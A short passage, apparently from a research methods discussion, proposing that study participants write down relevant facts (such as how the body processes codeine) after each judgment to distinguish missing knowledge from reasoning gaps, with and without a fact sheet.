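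After each judgment, participants should write down from memory the relevant facts they know, such as what the body does with codeine. In the group without help, this would separate people who lacked a fact from those who had it but didn't think to use it. An open question is better than multiple choice because people may recognise a fact that they couldn't have recalled. In the group with the fact sheet, anyone who states the facts correctly but still approves the wrong answer has a reasoning gap, while those who can't state the facts may not have understood the sheet.
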